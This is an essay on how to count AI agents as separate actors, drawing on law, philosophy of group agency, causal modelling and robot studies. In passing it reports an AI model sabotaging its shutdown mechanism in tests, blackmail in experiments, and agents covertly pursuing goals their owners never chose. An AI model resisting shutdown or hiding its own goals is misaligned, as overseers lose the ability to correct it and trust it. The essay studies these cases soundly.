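A company may run one agent to write a proposal and another to attack it, and there are good reasons to do so. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models also tend to go along with a majority, so Reid and colleagues list a "devil's advocate", an agent that argues against the others, as a possible remedy. The writer and the critic have opposite tasks, so if each separate interest counts as a separate party, the company seems to have turned itself into two parties.

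A defender can reply that the agents have different tasks but the interests at stake are the company's. The company avoids a bad proposal if the critic wins and keeps a good one if the writer wins, and no one else has a stake in which agent prevails. In a trial, by contrast, the defendant may go to prison if the prosecutor has the better argument.

Agents with a shared goal may even negotiate. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe robots that build a space station together but run into minor conflicts, for instance when fuel runs low or an object drifts away. They suggest that the robots could negotiate to settle these conflicts. One principal can therefore use bargaining to organise its own machines, so two agents that negotiate may still belong to the same party.

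This reply works less well once people have a stake in which agent prevails. Suppose a sales manager and a credit manager each run an agent, and their bonuses depend on whose agent prevails. The agents serve two people with separate interests, although a customer still deals with one company.

### Principals whose goals overlap

Most principals agree on some things and disagree on others. Rosenschein and Genesereth point out that even enemy vehicles on a battlefield may both gain by avoiding a fight. Durfee and Rosenschein give the example of a labour negotiation, in which both sides want a contract but prefer different terms. They ask whether agents representing the two sides have a common goal, but leave the question open.

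The overlap is not in itself a problem for the principal-based view, because interests can be separate without being opposed. A union and an employer, for example, are two parties even if they settle within an hour.

But when interests overlap, the count depends on the issue. The ten van owners may share one interest in lower parking charges but have ten separate interests at the loading bay. If we counted people as separate parties whenever their interests might diverge over anything, almost any two people would qualify, including a couple who run a single van from a joint bank account. Durfee and Rosenschein call the range between common and separate goals a slippery slope with no clear dividing line. The one-centre view had the same problem, because control also comes in degrees.

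The opposite problem arises when one person owns two companies. The companies are separate parties, although they seem to share a single set of interests. A defender can answer that the interests are separate if we look beyond the owner, because each company has its own creditors, who may lose out if its money goes to the other.

### Agents that stray from their principals' goals

An agent can fail its principal through a simple misunderstanding. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose but leaves out the departure airport and ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Neither the contractor nor the company wanted this, but the mistake does not create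 a new party with its own interests. Yang and Zhai similarly argue that a car owner who hands the driving entirely to an AI agrees to bear the consequences of its errors.

An agent with lasting goals of its own is a more serious exception. Yang and Zhai discuss "survival-driven" agents, which would hold their own resources and compete with humans almost as another species. They expect such agents to remain uncommon because building them would be risky and of little economic use, and most of their analysis assumes that agents serve humans. Their reasons apply to what people will choose to build, and less to behaviour that nobody designed, such as the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments.

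The principal-based count still works for some purposes when this happens. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has begun to favour one supplier for reasons of its own. The supplier can still bill the company, because the order came from the company's agent. Arbel and his co-authors call this link between an AI's action and the human or organisation behind it "thin identity". The company, however, already knows that it is the principal, and needs to find out which of its running agents share the unwanted goal.

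## The view that an actor is a coherent set of goals

On the view that an actor is a coherent set of goals, agents that pursue the same goal together are one actor, however many there are and whoever gives them orders. If a company's purchasing agent has begun to favour one supplier, the company should therefore look for all the agents working together to favour that supplier and treat them as one actor.

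Such an actor can include agents with different owners and leave out others under the same dispatcher. Suppose ten vans, each with a different owner, share a dispatcher, and the agents in vans 2, 5 and 9 regularly send business to one charging station without the dispatcher noticing. When van 2 can't get there, van 5 makes the detour instead. Counting by owner makes these vans three actors, counting by dispatcher groups them with the other seven, and counting by goals makes them one actor, at least where charging is concerned.

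Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick identity" for identifying an AI agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. Thin identity requires much less. They compare it to banks' anti-money-laundering checks on customers, which attach a person's name to each transaction.

### Why a link to a human is not enough

Thin identity is itself hard to establish. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an AI agent risks liability, so even careful users would prefer harm to be hard to trace to them. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

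Even if we could trace every action to a person, something would still be missing. The article illustrates this with an imagined legal system that can hold only employers liable. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, the courts could make Wal-Mart pay but could do nothing to the employee. Making Wal-Mart pay is reasonable if a manager ignored warning signs, but often the company could not have known what the employee was planning. The employee did know, and could have prevented the killings by not committing them.

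The comparison works only if AI agents have goals that their owners neither chose nor know about. Arbel and colleagues argue that current training methods make this likely. Developers reward a model for good answers, and the model generalises from those examples, sometimes in ways the developers did not intend. Similarly, a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may learn that urinating in the bedroom is allowed. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a test, which rewards persistence. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent encounters while working shape its goals further, so nobody has written down the full set.

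The comparison also assumes that AI agents respond to penalties. The article argues that an agent that can work around a missing tool or a slow machine will take a fine into account if it knows about the fine and paying would get in the way of its goal. The three authors built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch language models adjust. The simulation shows that models can respond to penalties they are told about, but it is weak evidence that they would do so reliably during a long job with little supervision.

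A penalty also has to reach the right agent. In another of the article's examples, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and go to prison while Betty carries on. The law then has to punish both, as if they were one.

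Suppose the city suspends van 3 for a day because it crossed a closed bridge. If van 3's agent is trying to maximise its own earnings, it loses a day of them. If all ten agents are trying to maximise the fleet's total earnings, the other nine can take over van 3's parcels, and the fleet may lose almost nothing. The city would then have to penalise the whole fleet to deter it.

### The home-network story, counted three ways

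Arbel and colleagues propose counting AI agents by their coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, a method they call psychological individuation. They adapt the idea from John Locke's theory of persons. On their account, mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states characteristically do. Suppose van 3's agent takes a detour because it believes the main road is blocked and its goal is to reach the depot by noon. If the same belief also sends van 7 on a detour toward the same goal, the bundle includes both vans. If van 7 belongs to a rival and only overhears the news, the two vans share a belief but not a goal.

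The home-network story is a harder test of this view. The householder's assistant is a future version of Claude, Anthropic's model. The small open-source agents, called Qwens, consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs, and pass its data back. The Claudes and a service built on a future GPT model then work out some proposals. The agent that nobody claims identifies itself as a particular build of Claude and authorises one of the proposed routings.

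The three ways of counting give different results for different parts of this group:

| Agents | By controller | By principal | By shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and its seventeen copies | One, if the original can overrule the copies | One, since all serve the householder | One if all pursue a faster connection for the house; up to eighteen if each pursues only its own task |
| Claude and the home-automation device, Alexa | Two, if neither commands the other | One | One or two, depending on whether their goals match |
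| Claude and MeshBoost's AIs | Two | Two | One if they pursue the same result; two if MeshBoost is gathering data for its own ends |
| The unclaimed Claude | Depends on who gave it orders | Depends on whom it served | Depends on whose goals it advanced |

The first two methods differ most clearly on Alexa, because it serves the same person as Claude but doesn't have to take orders from it. The unclaimed Claude might be one of the eighteen, or it might have worked for a stranger, so we can learn little from the model's name. In one variation that Arbel and colleagues consider, a single user has a GPT model build a network of hijacked machines, and the householder's Claude, which had no part in the plan, is caught in the trap.

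The count by goals is the least certain of the three. Records of ownership and permissions would fill in most of the first two columns, but the last would need evidence about behaviour. Depending on that evidence, the whole group could be one actor or more than twenty. Arbel and colleagues accept that coherent bundles are very difficult to find in a swarm.

### When a group has goals of its own

Philosophers faced a similar problem with human organisations long before AI swarms existed. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), extends their work to AI and gives three conditions that any agent must meet:

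- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

These conditions don't require a body or a brain. A company can keep its beliefs in its accounts and its goals in a business plan, and act through its staff. List suggests that we can regard such groups as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures in place of electronic hardware.

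List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really is one, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, striking workers, or villagers who cooperate on a public good, since we can explain what they do by looking at the individuals. The same is true of ten rival vans that all pull over for an ambulance.

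Carol Rovane reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *The Bounds of Agency*, she distinguishes persons from human beings and identifies each person by a commitment to a unifying project. A person is unified by having a rational point of view, which commits them to resolving contradictions among their beliefs, accepting what those beliefs imply and ranking their preferences consistently.

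Metapsychology notes two surprising consequences of this view, that several human beings can make up one person and that one human being can contain several. Similarly, eighteen instances of Claude committed to a single project could be one agent. A single model that negotiates for two rival shops in separate conversations could be two agents, since there is no commitment to make the two conversations consistent with each other.

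### Three reviewers and a contradiction

A group does not become coherent just because all its members are. Suppose a company uses three AI agents to review new software, which it releases only if somebody has tested it and the right manager has authorised it. Each reviewer examines the records and votes on three claims:

| | Tested | Authorised | Tested and authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
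| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but most reviewers believe the software is tested, most believe it is authorised, and most believe it is not both. This is called the discursive dilemma.

Replacing the majority rule with a different threshold doesn't help. The claims "tested", "authorised" and "not both" each have two supporters out of three. If a rule looks only at the number of supporters and treats all claims alike, it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because rejecting "not both" means saying that the software is both tested and authorised. List cites general results showing that a rational group's view on an issue can't always be a function, such as the majority, of its members' views on that issue alone.

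To stay consistent, the reviewers therefore have to give something up:

- They can vote only on "tested" and "authorised" and accept whatever follows. The software goes out, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't.
- They can vote only on the conclusion. The software stays in, but the group has no agreed reason for holding it back.
- They can let one reviewer decide everything, in which case the group's views are just that reviewer's views.
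- They can require unanimity. In this case the group then has no view on any of the three claims.

Suppose they choose the first option and spread the votes over a week. On Monday the group finds that the software is tested, and on Tuesday that it is authorised. On Wednesday somebody asks whether to release it. If the group stands by its earlier findings, the answer is yes, even though a poll of the reviewers about the release would have given the answer no.

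The group and its members can disagree even more if there is a third requirement, that the software is documented, and each reviewer doubts a different requirement. Each requirement then has a majority of two to one, so the group approves the release, but no reviewer believes that the software meets all three. List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members shares, and it may then be hard to blame the members for what the group does.

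This is the best reason to regard such a group as an actor distinct from its members. The members' opinions, the procedure and the earlier votes together determine the group's view on a question, but the members' views on that question alone do not. Having a procedure is not enough to make the group an agent, because a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure. By List's conditions, the group would also need a goal, such as keeping faulty software from customers, and the power to act on it by releasing or blocking the software.

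It is less clear whether the group is an additional actor or replaces its members. List describes group agents as existing over and above the individuals, so three reviewers who form one would make four agents. Rovane's account suggests that if the reviewers gave up all their separate projects for the group's, only one agent would remain, with three parts. Some philosophers object that even selfless members can still reason and act for themselves. An outsider may not need to settle this to deal with the group, but it matters to anyone who wants to hold one reviewer responsible.

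### Copies that drift apart

Copies of one agent may not all share its goals. How much they share depends partly on what the original passes on, which could be only the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. After that, each copy builds up its own context. If copy 5 reads that the nearby access points are free for anyone to use, while copy 12 reads that one of them belongs to a defence contractor, the two may recommend opposite things within minutes.

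A defender of the view can reply that different beliefs don't make two actors. One way to check whether the copies differ only in their beliefs is to let them exchange everything they have learned. If they then agree on a plan, they had the same goals and lacked only information, like the separated vans that could not see each other's coins. If they still disagree, their goals have probably drifted too. This can easily happen with language models, which take many of their goals from the context. For example, copy 12's goals may change if it alone is instructed to keep costs down.

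Even perfect copies can have different goals if the goals refer to the agent that holds them. Arbel and colleagues call such goals indexical. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Ten vans could run the same software with the same instruction, "maximise my earnings", and still have ten competing goals, because "my" refers to a different van each time. If the instruction were "maximise the fleet's earnings", they would share one goal.

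As evidence of how models treat their copies, Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research of whether models would prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance rose in all the models that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models may just have been reacting to more dramatic wording. The change to "the machine" affected only o3, which newer models have since replaced.

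The answer affects what developers should do. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues observe that this promise can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic preserves shares that agent's goals. If the agent is a single conversation or a whole swarm, preserving the weights may not reassure it.

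An agent can also change gradually without splitting. Over a year it may receive new weights, revised instructions and a different memory. Arbel and colleagues admit that psychological continuity does not establish how much change an agent can survive. For deterrence, a defender could ask whether today's agent still cares about what last year's agent stood to lose. This question is narrower than whether the two are identical, though it won't always have a clear answer.

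### What behaviour can show

Arbel and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that we can't see goals. Two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one. Anyone with access to a model's weights can inspect billions of numbers and still not know what they mean.

We can still test for shared goals by interfering with one agent and watching the others. If the city takes van 3 off the road and the other vans deliver its parcels without asking for anything in return, they are probably working toward a common total. If they take only the profitable parcels, they probably aren't. Investigators use similar methods on companies they suspect of price-fixing. But the test takes time, and many agents in a swarm exist for only a few minutes. An agent that knows about the test might also behave differently during it. Arbel and colleagues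 propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, that would give AI agents a reason to sort themselves by their goals, so nobody would need to measure those goals from outside.

A related objection is that coherent behaviour may not amount to having goals. Arbel and colleagues cite bacteria, which swim towards nutrients, and slime moulds, which lay out efficient networks, as systems that respond to incentives. To influence an AI agent, they argue, we need only know that it acts as if it were rationally pursuing a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further, holding that anything is an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behaviour usefully and extensively.

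Unlike Dennett, List takes successful prediction as good evidence that something is an agent, but holds that an agent must actually have the states in his three conditions. This difference can change how many actors we count. Ten independent vans that obey the same one-way signs move in an orderly pattern, and an observer might predict them quite well by supposing that "the fleet" wants smooth traffic. If the city removes the signs, the order disappears and no van tries to restore it. A fleet that really had the goal would look for another way to achieve it. On List's account, it would also need something that represents the goal, such as a shared plan that the vans consult and update.

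### How much coherence is enough

Coherence comes in degrees, as control and overlapping interests do. No company is perfectly consistent, and few people are. List allows for deep and lasting conflict among a group's members, including power struggles over its objectives, but still counts the group as an agent as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behavior. Rovane instead requires a commitment to rational unity, which an agent can have without living up to it. If the reviewers discover that they have contradicted themselves, they show this commitment by going back to fix the contradiction rather than ignoring it and moving on to the next vote.

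Both answers help with messy groups, but both still need a threshold. The three vans that favour one charging station act as one actor when charging and, as far as anyone knows, as three in everything else. If we count them as one actor, van 2's agent seems to be part of that actor and also an actor on its owner's behalf. Rovane can accept this, since she already allows several persons in one human being, but it would be less convenient for a court that has to decide whom to penalise.

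### Groups whose parts keep each other going

A rival account, which doesn't require shared goals, comes from enactivism, a school of thought that explains agency by the way living things maintain themselves. On this account, a group is an individual if its processes sustain one another and each would run down if the others stopped. A plant's roots, stem and leaves depend on one another in this way, but a crystal doesn't meet the condition because it persists without doing anything once it has formed.

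Two people who agree to paint their house together don't form an individual, since either could carry on if the other stopped. If they start a painting firm in which one finds customers and the other paints, they may well form an individual, because neither job can continue for long without the other. The members needn't agree with the group's purpose or even know what it is, and some can be machines.

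This account often agrees with a count by goals. In the company fleet, deliveries earn the money that pays for fuel, repairs and the dispatcher, and the dispatcher keeps the deliveries coming, so the fleet is one individual. The vans with the favourite charging station share a goal, but van 2 would keep running without vans 5 and 9, so this account doesn't count them as one individual. Conversely, if ten rival owners could no longer find work without their shared dispatcher, and the dispatcher lived on their fees, the whole arrangement might qualify as one individual even though the owners' goals conflict.

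The account is practical because payments, power supplies and repairs are easier to trace than goals. Its weakness is that separate parties can also depend on each other. A factory and its only supplier may both fail if either one closes, but they still bargain over prices. Mutual dependence still matters for deterrence. If Anna and Betty ran a business that neither could run alone, sending Anna to prison would deprive Betty of her living, whether or not she cared about her sister.

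## The view that the count depends on the purpose of counting

The fourth view is that the right count depends on what somebody needs it for. The earlier views each use one fact to decide the count for every purpose: who gives the orders, whose interests are at stake, or which goals the agents share.

A delivery company shows why this view is attractive. A customer whose parcel has gone missing can treat the company as one party, because she doesn't care which of its forty employees mislaid it. The manager who plans next week's shifts has to count forty people, because two of them can't work on Sunday. The customer and the manager may agree on every fact about the company, so neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. A count can still be wrong on this view, for example if the manager planned shifts for thirty people.

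### One agent from outside, many from inside

According to Boer and Sileno, we take the external view of a system to interpret what it does and the internal view to design it. One of their examples is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had many question-answering components that competed to produce the highest-scoring answer, but to the other contestants it was one opponent.

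On their account, which draws on Dennett's, a system looks like one agent when observers can reliably predict its behavior by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Watson's opponents, for example, did better by assuming that it wanted to win than by tracing the scores of its components.

A single interface helps a system look like one agent, and Boer and Sileno note that the software around today's models can hide many components behind a single interface. But a single interface isn't enough. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund on Monday and denies it on Tuesday because a different agent is answering, the customer will soon stop predicting its behavior as if it were one agent.

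Boer and Sileno suggest that observers choose a view based on how much it tells them about what they care about and how much effort it takes. They borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a farmer blames a famine on drought, while an international body blames the government for not storing enough food. The farmer and the international body pick out different causes because they want to do different things about the famine, though they may agree about the rain and the food stores.

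The internal view can even give a smaller number than the external one. Suppose a company sells reports that one agent writes and another checks, and advertises two separate opinions. Boer and Sileno argue that a checker which runs on the same model as the writer and reads the same text will treat the writer's work as its own and defend it. They cite a hiring study in which applicants, whatever their qualifications, were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if they wrote their résumés with the same model the recruiter used to judge them. An engineer who needs independent opinions may therefore have to count the writer and the checker as one.

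### Teams inside teams

In a holonic multi-agent system, a group of agents is itself an agent at the next level up. The name comes from "holon", Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole in itself and part of a larger whole. For example, the vans at one depot could form a unit that exchanges parcels with other depots, and the depots could form a company that deals with customers. The number of agents in such a system depends on the level at which one counts them.

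Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, cite holonic systems as a precedent for their "9A Framework", a scheme for describing research teams that include people and AI. In the framework, an actor can be a researcher, an AI agent or a whole team, depending on what the analysis is meant to show. They say a team should be split when differences among its members affect who does the work or who may make a decision.

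One of their cases is the Virtual Lab, in which a human researcher sets the objective, an AI "principal investigator" directs the discussions, and other AI agents act as scientists. Someone comparing its results with another lab's could treat it as one actor, but to find out who could have stopped a bad experiment, they would have to look at the members separately, because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a critic agent may find a problem without having the authority to halt the work.

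The framework helps people describe a team once they have a purpose in mind, but it doesn't provide a test of whether a group behaves enough like one actor for describing it as one to be useful.

### Does the number of agents depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument, that nobody can judge whether something is an agent without first making certain choices. They start from an existing account on which a system needs four things to be an agent, and they argue that each requires a choice:

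- It needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as an object in the world. A thermostat could similarly include the heater or stop at the switch.
- It must be the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. To test this in a causal model, we have to choose which variables the model includes, and with different variables the same model may or may not contain an agent.
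- It must have a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the room to 20°C", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. We need some principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- It must adapt its behaviour to what it encounters. A working thermostat switches the heating on and off as the room changes, but it always follows the same rule. We have to decide whether only a change in the rule would count as adapting.

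Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. They conclude that agency depends on the frame because an agent must meet all four conditions, and checking each one requires a choice.

Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that choices are needed, but their claim that these choices are arbitrary is harder to defend. Someone who wants to predict a heating bill has a good reason to include the heater. Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and no rule for choosing a frame, although they mention usefulness, in the spirit of Dennett, as a possible rule. If usefulness is the rule, the choice isn't arbitrary, because it depends on a purpose.

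They also don't discuss the number of agents. They observe that we get a different agent if we draw the boundary differently, but they ask whether a system is an agent at all. Their point about boundaries suggests an extension to counting. We can draw one boundary around ten vans and get one candidate agent, or draw a boundary around each van and get ten. Each candidate would still have to meet the other three conditions.

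The actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, shows that the number can change. Its actor chooses actions, and its critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose van 3's software works this way. The actor picks whichever route the critic rates highest, and the critic only tries to make its ratings accurate. Neither is trying to earn money, but together they pick the routes that earn the most.

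Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, analysed a one-step system of this kind and found two agents in the full causal model. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that a simpler model, with a single agent that pursues the reward directly, is also valid. By "valid" they mean that if we intervene in the detailed system and translate the result into the simpler model's terms, it matches that model's prediction. So even counting the ten independent vans as ten assumes a level of description, because each van's software might contain two agents.

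The same researchers show that some groupings work much better than others. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gains from some pollution at home and suffers from the world's total, and each country sets its level of pollution by a vote. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels with a model that contained only five agents, one for each country. They compared its errors with those of a forecast that assumed no change:

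| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating each country as one agent worked very well under two of the rules and was worse than useless under the random one. A forecaster may want to count countries because it takes less work than counting citizens, but that doesn't make the count a good one. The simulation is a proof of concept with simple preferences, and a random draw is hard to predict however the agents are counted, so the last row doesn't show that such a country could never be one agent.

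Jørgensen and colleagues also address a trivial way to describe any group as an agent, which is to say that it is indifferent to what happens. That description fits any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. They therefore ask whether a group's policy changes with its circumstances, and prove that, under certain conditions, a group fails this test if none of its parts would ever change its own policy. For example, ten vans that kept to a fixed timetable whatever customers paid would not together count as a fleet pursuing earnings.

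### Organisations as social actors

Sociologists and management scholars face the same choice of levels. In *Finding the Organization in Organizational Theory*, King, Felin and Whetten (2010) complain that their field usually portrays an organisation as a collection of individuals, a node in a network or a bundle of processes. They want to study the organisation itself as a social actor, on the assumptions that others treat it as one, which they call external attribution, and that it has intentions of its own.

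It isn't obvious what an organisation's own intentions would be. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind", a set of long-lived beliefs about the world and intentions about how it will be, which drives what the organisation does. A plan to open a depot in every city could belong to such a mind if it outlasted the managers who wrote it. *Interpreting Organizations* requires a rational point of view from which the organisation deliberates and can bear responsibility, much as Rovane requires one for persons.

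A group can have either of these features without the other. If ten rival owners paint their vans the same colour, the public may treat the vans as one firm, even though the owners have no common plan. Vans 2, 5 and 9 share a goal because they secretly favour one charging station, but nobody outside the group treats them as a party. On King and colleagues' account, neither group is a social actor.

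This restricts the purpose-based view, since a group doesn't gain intentions just because outsiders find it convenient to deal with. A defender can accept the restriction and say that our purposes determine which of the existing units we count. The customer may choose to deal with the delivery company or with one of its drivers, but can't deal with everyone in the city who owns a blue van as a single actor.

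### What people see in a group of robots

External attribution is easy to change. In *You Had Me at Hello*, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues (2022) asked 166 people to imagine approaching a help desk staffed by three robots. Each person watched seven of 42 short animations in which the robots introduced themselves. The researchers varied who spoke, whether the robots used "I" or "we", and whether they had the same name and voice. Participants described the robots in their own words and answered questions about how unified the group seemed. The researchers converted these answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

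| | Different names and voices | Same name and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship labels: "are one" | 2.0% | 26.6% |
| Relationship labels: "individuals" | 46.4% | 8.2% |
| Average unity score | 54.0 | 79.9 |

The percentages are shares of the labels that the researchers gave the descriptions, excluding descriptions that showed no view of the relationship. One participant decided that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units." Robots that introduced themselves only with "we are" scored 86.7 for unity, while those that used "I am" scored 65.9.

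The participants saw drawings, not working robots, and the coders' agreement on "are one" was only modest after Bejarano and colleagues corrected for chance. Even when the robots shared a name and voice, most of the labels were something other than "are one". Still, names and voices had a large effect, and the animations didn't show who or what controlled the robots.

*Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whom people blamed for the mistakes of one real robot. Twelve people met the robot as a single character called Ping. Another twelve met two characters, Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole body. For the last twelve, Ping controlled the head and base, and Pong controlled the arm. The researchers scripted all the dialogue and planned the robot's errors.

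While sorting blocks in one task, the robot failed to pick one up and dropped another off the table. Everyone who had met only Ping blamed Ping. When the two characters shared the body, eight of the twelve participants blamed both. When Pong controlled the arm, eight of the twelve blamed Pong alone. In a second task, the robot swept everybody's blocks off the table, and the answers followed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two-character groups was not statistically significant. The robot had to turn its base to make this error, which may have led people to blame Ping as well.

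Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could assign work that often fails to a minor character, so that users keep trusting the rest of the robot. Their evidence is weak. In their main analysis, they found no sign that splitting the robot protected people's trust in Ping. They found a difference between the characters only in an exploratory analysis, after swapping the answers of four people who had apparently mixed up the names.

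### Who chooses the purpose

Their suggestion also shows a problem with letting the count depend on purpose. If the number of parties can be chosen, a wrongdoer will choose whichever number suits it. A company could present its ten vans as one fleet when it wants a bulk discount on fuel, and as ten independent agents when van 3 injures a cyclist.

A defender can reply that the purpose determines the count, and the party being counted doesn't choose the purpose. The robot's designer chose the names Ping and Pong but didn't choose what other people have to decide about the robot. Somebody deciding whether to let its arm handle a glass has reason to distrust the arm, whatever its name, while somebody deciding whether to return the robot to the shop is dealing with one faulty product.

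The ten vans allow a stricter test. Suppose the city has three questions about them:

| The city's question | Company fleet | Self-organising fleet | Shared dispatcher | Independent vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parking spaces do the vans need overnight? | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| How many agents decide whether the vans clear a bridge in the next minute? | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| How many owners pay if parking charges rise? | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

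The reply works well here because each question has a definite answer, which no owner can change by describing the vans differently. For example, calling ten vans a single actor doesn't reduce the number of parking spaces they need.

The question about the bridge gives the same numbers as the one-centre view, and the question about charges gives the same numbers as a count of principals. A defender of the purpose-based view can therefore say that the other two views answer different questions and don't conflict. Supporters of those views are unlikely to agree, because they want to know how many parties there are, not only how many agents decide or how many owners pay. The defender has to deny that this further question has its own answer.

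The reply is weaker when an owner changes the facts. If the company transfers each van to a separate subsidiary, the number of owners rises from one to ten, although the city is still asking the same question. The city could instead ask who ultimately receives the earnings, but it would first have to notice the transfers. Noticing them matters even more where each party gets a bid or a vote.

The count is also unclear when the purpose is vague. Suppose the city allows each party to occupy only one loading bay at a time. If the rule exists to give every business a fair chance, the ten owners who share a dispatcher may occupy ten bays. If it exists to stop any single planner from shutting competitors out of the street, they may occupy only one. The owners can lobby for the reading that gives them ten. The company fleet gets one bay and the independent vans get ten on either reading, so the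 city could apply the rule to them for years without deciding its purpose.

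## One controller serving principals who disagree

When ten competing van owners share a dispatcher, one controller makes all the decisions, but each owner keeps only what their own van earns. Economists have worked out when one controller can serve several people consistently, and courts have had to decide whether rival firms under common management still count as competitors.

### A fixed weight for each owner

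Suppose the dispatcher has a day's worth of well-paid urgent parcels to allocate between two of the owners. If van 3 gets them all, its owner values the day at 30 points and van 7's owner values it at 0. If van 7 gets them all, the values are reversed. If the dispatcher splits them, each owner values the day at 20, because neither van has to rush its last deliveries. These points are utilities, which measure how much an owner wants an outcome.

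A sensible dispatcher would choose a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one that can't be improved for one owner without making the other worse off. All three plans above are Pareto-optimal. A plan that sent both vans to the wrong depot and gave each owner 10 would not be, since splitting the parcels would be better for both.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem on how to combine several people's preferences into one. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply it to a controller that acts for several principals. Their version has three conditions:

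- Each principal judges a plan by its expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is.
- The principals agree on how likely each outcome is under every plan.
- The controller follows a Pareto-optimal plan, and may choose between plans at random.

Under these conditions, the controller acts as if it were maximising a single sum in which each principal's utility has a fixed weight. The weights decide which plan wins:

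| Weights (owner 3, owner 7) | All to van 3 | Split | All to van 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 15 | **20** | 15 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | **21** | 20 | 9 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | **24** | 20 | 6 |

The dispatcher stops splitting the parcels once owner 3's weight passes two thirds.

A graph helps explain why the weights must exist. Each plan is a point, with owner 3's expected utility on one axis and owner 7's on the other. The dispatcher can choose between two plans at random, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between them. The reachable points therefore form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the outer edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Conversely, a plan that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if every weight is above zero. If an owner's weight were zero,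 the dispatcher could waste that owner's whole day without lowering the sum.

This result strengthens the view that a system with one centre of decision is one actor. That view requires the system to act on a single score, and a dispatcher that follows a Pareto-optimal plan does so even when its owners have different rewards, whether or not anybody has written the score down.

But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, and each owner would like a higher weight. Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning until the owners agree on how to compare their points. If owner 7 doubled all her points, her preferences would stay the same, but her influence on the sum would double. So the owners have to settle part of their disagreement before the dispatcher starts work.

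### When the owners disagree about the facts

The second condition, that the principals share beliefs, often fails. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. As with the parcels, each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

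If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

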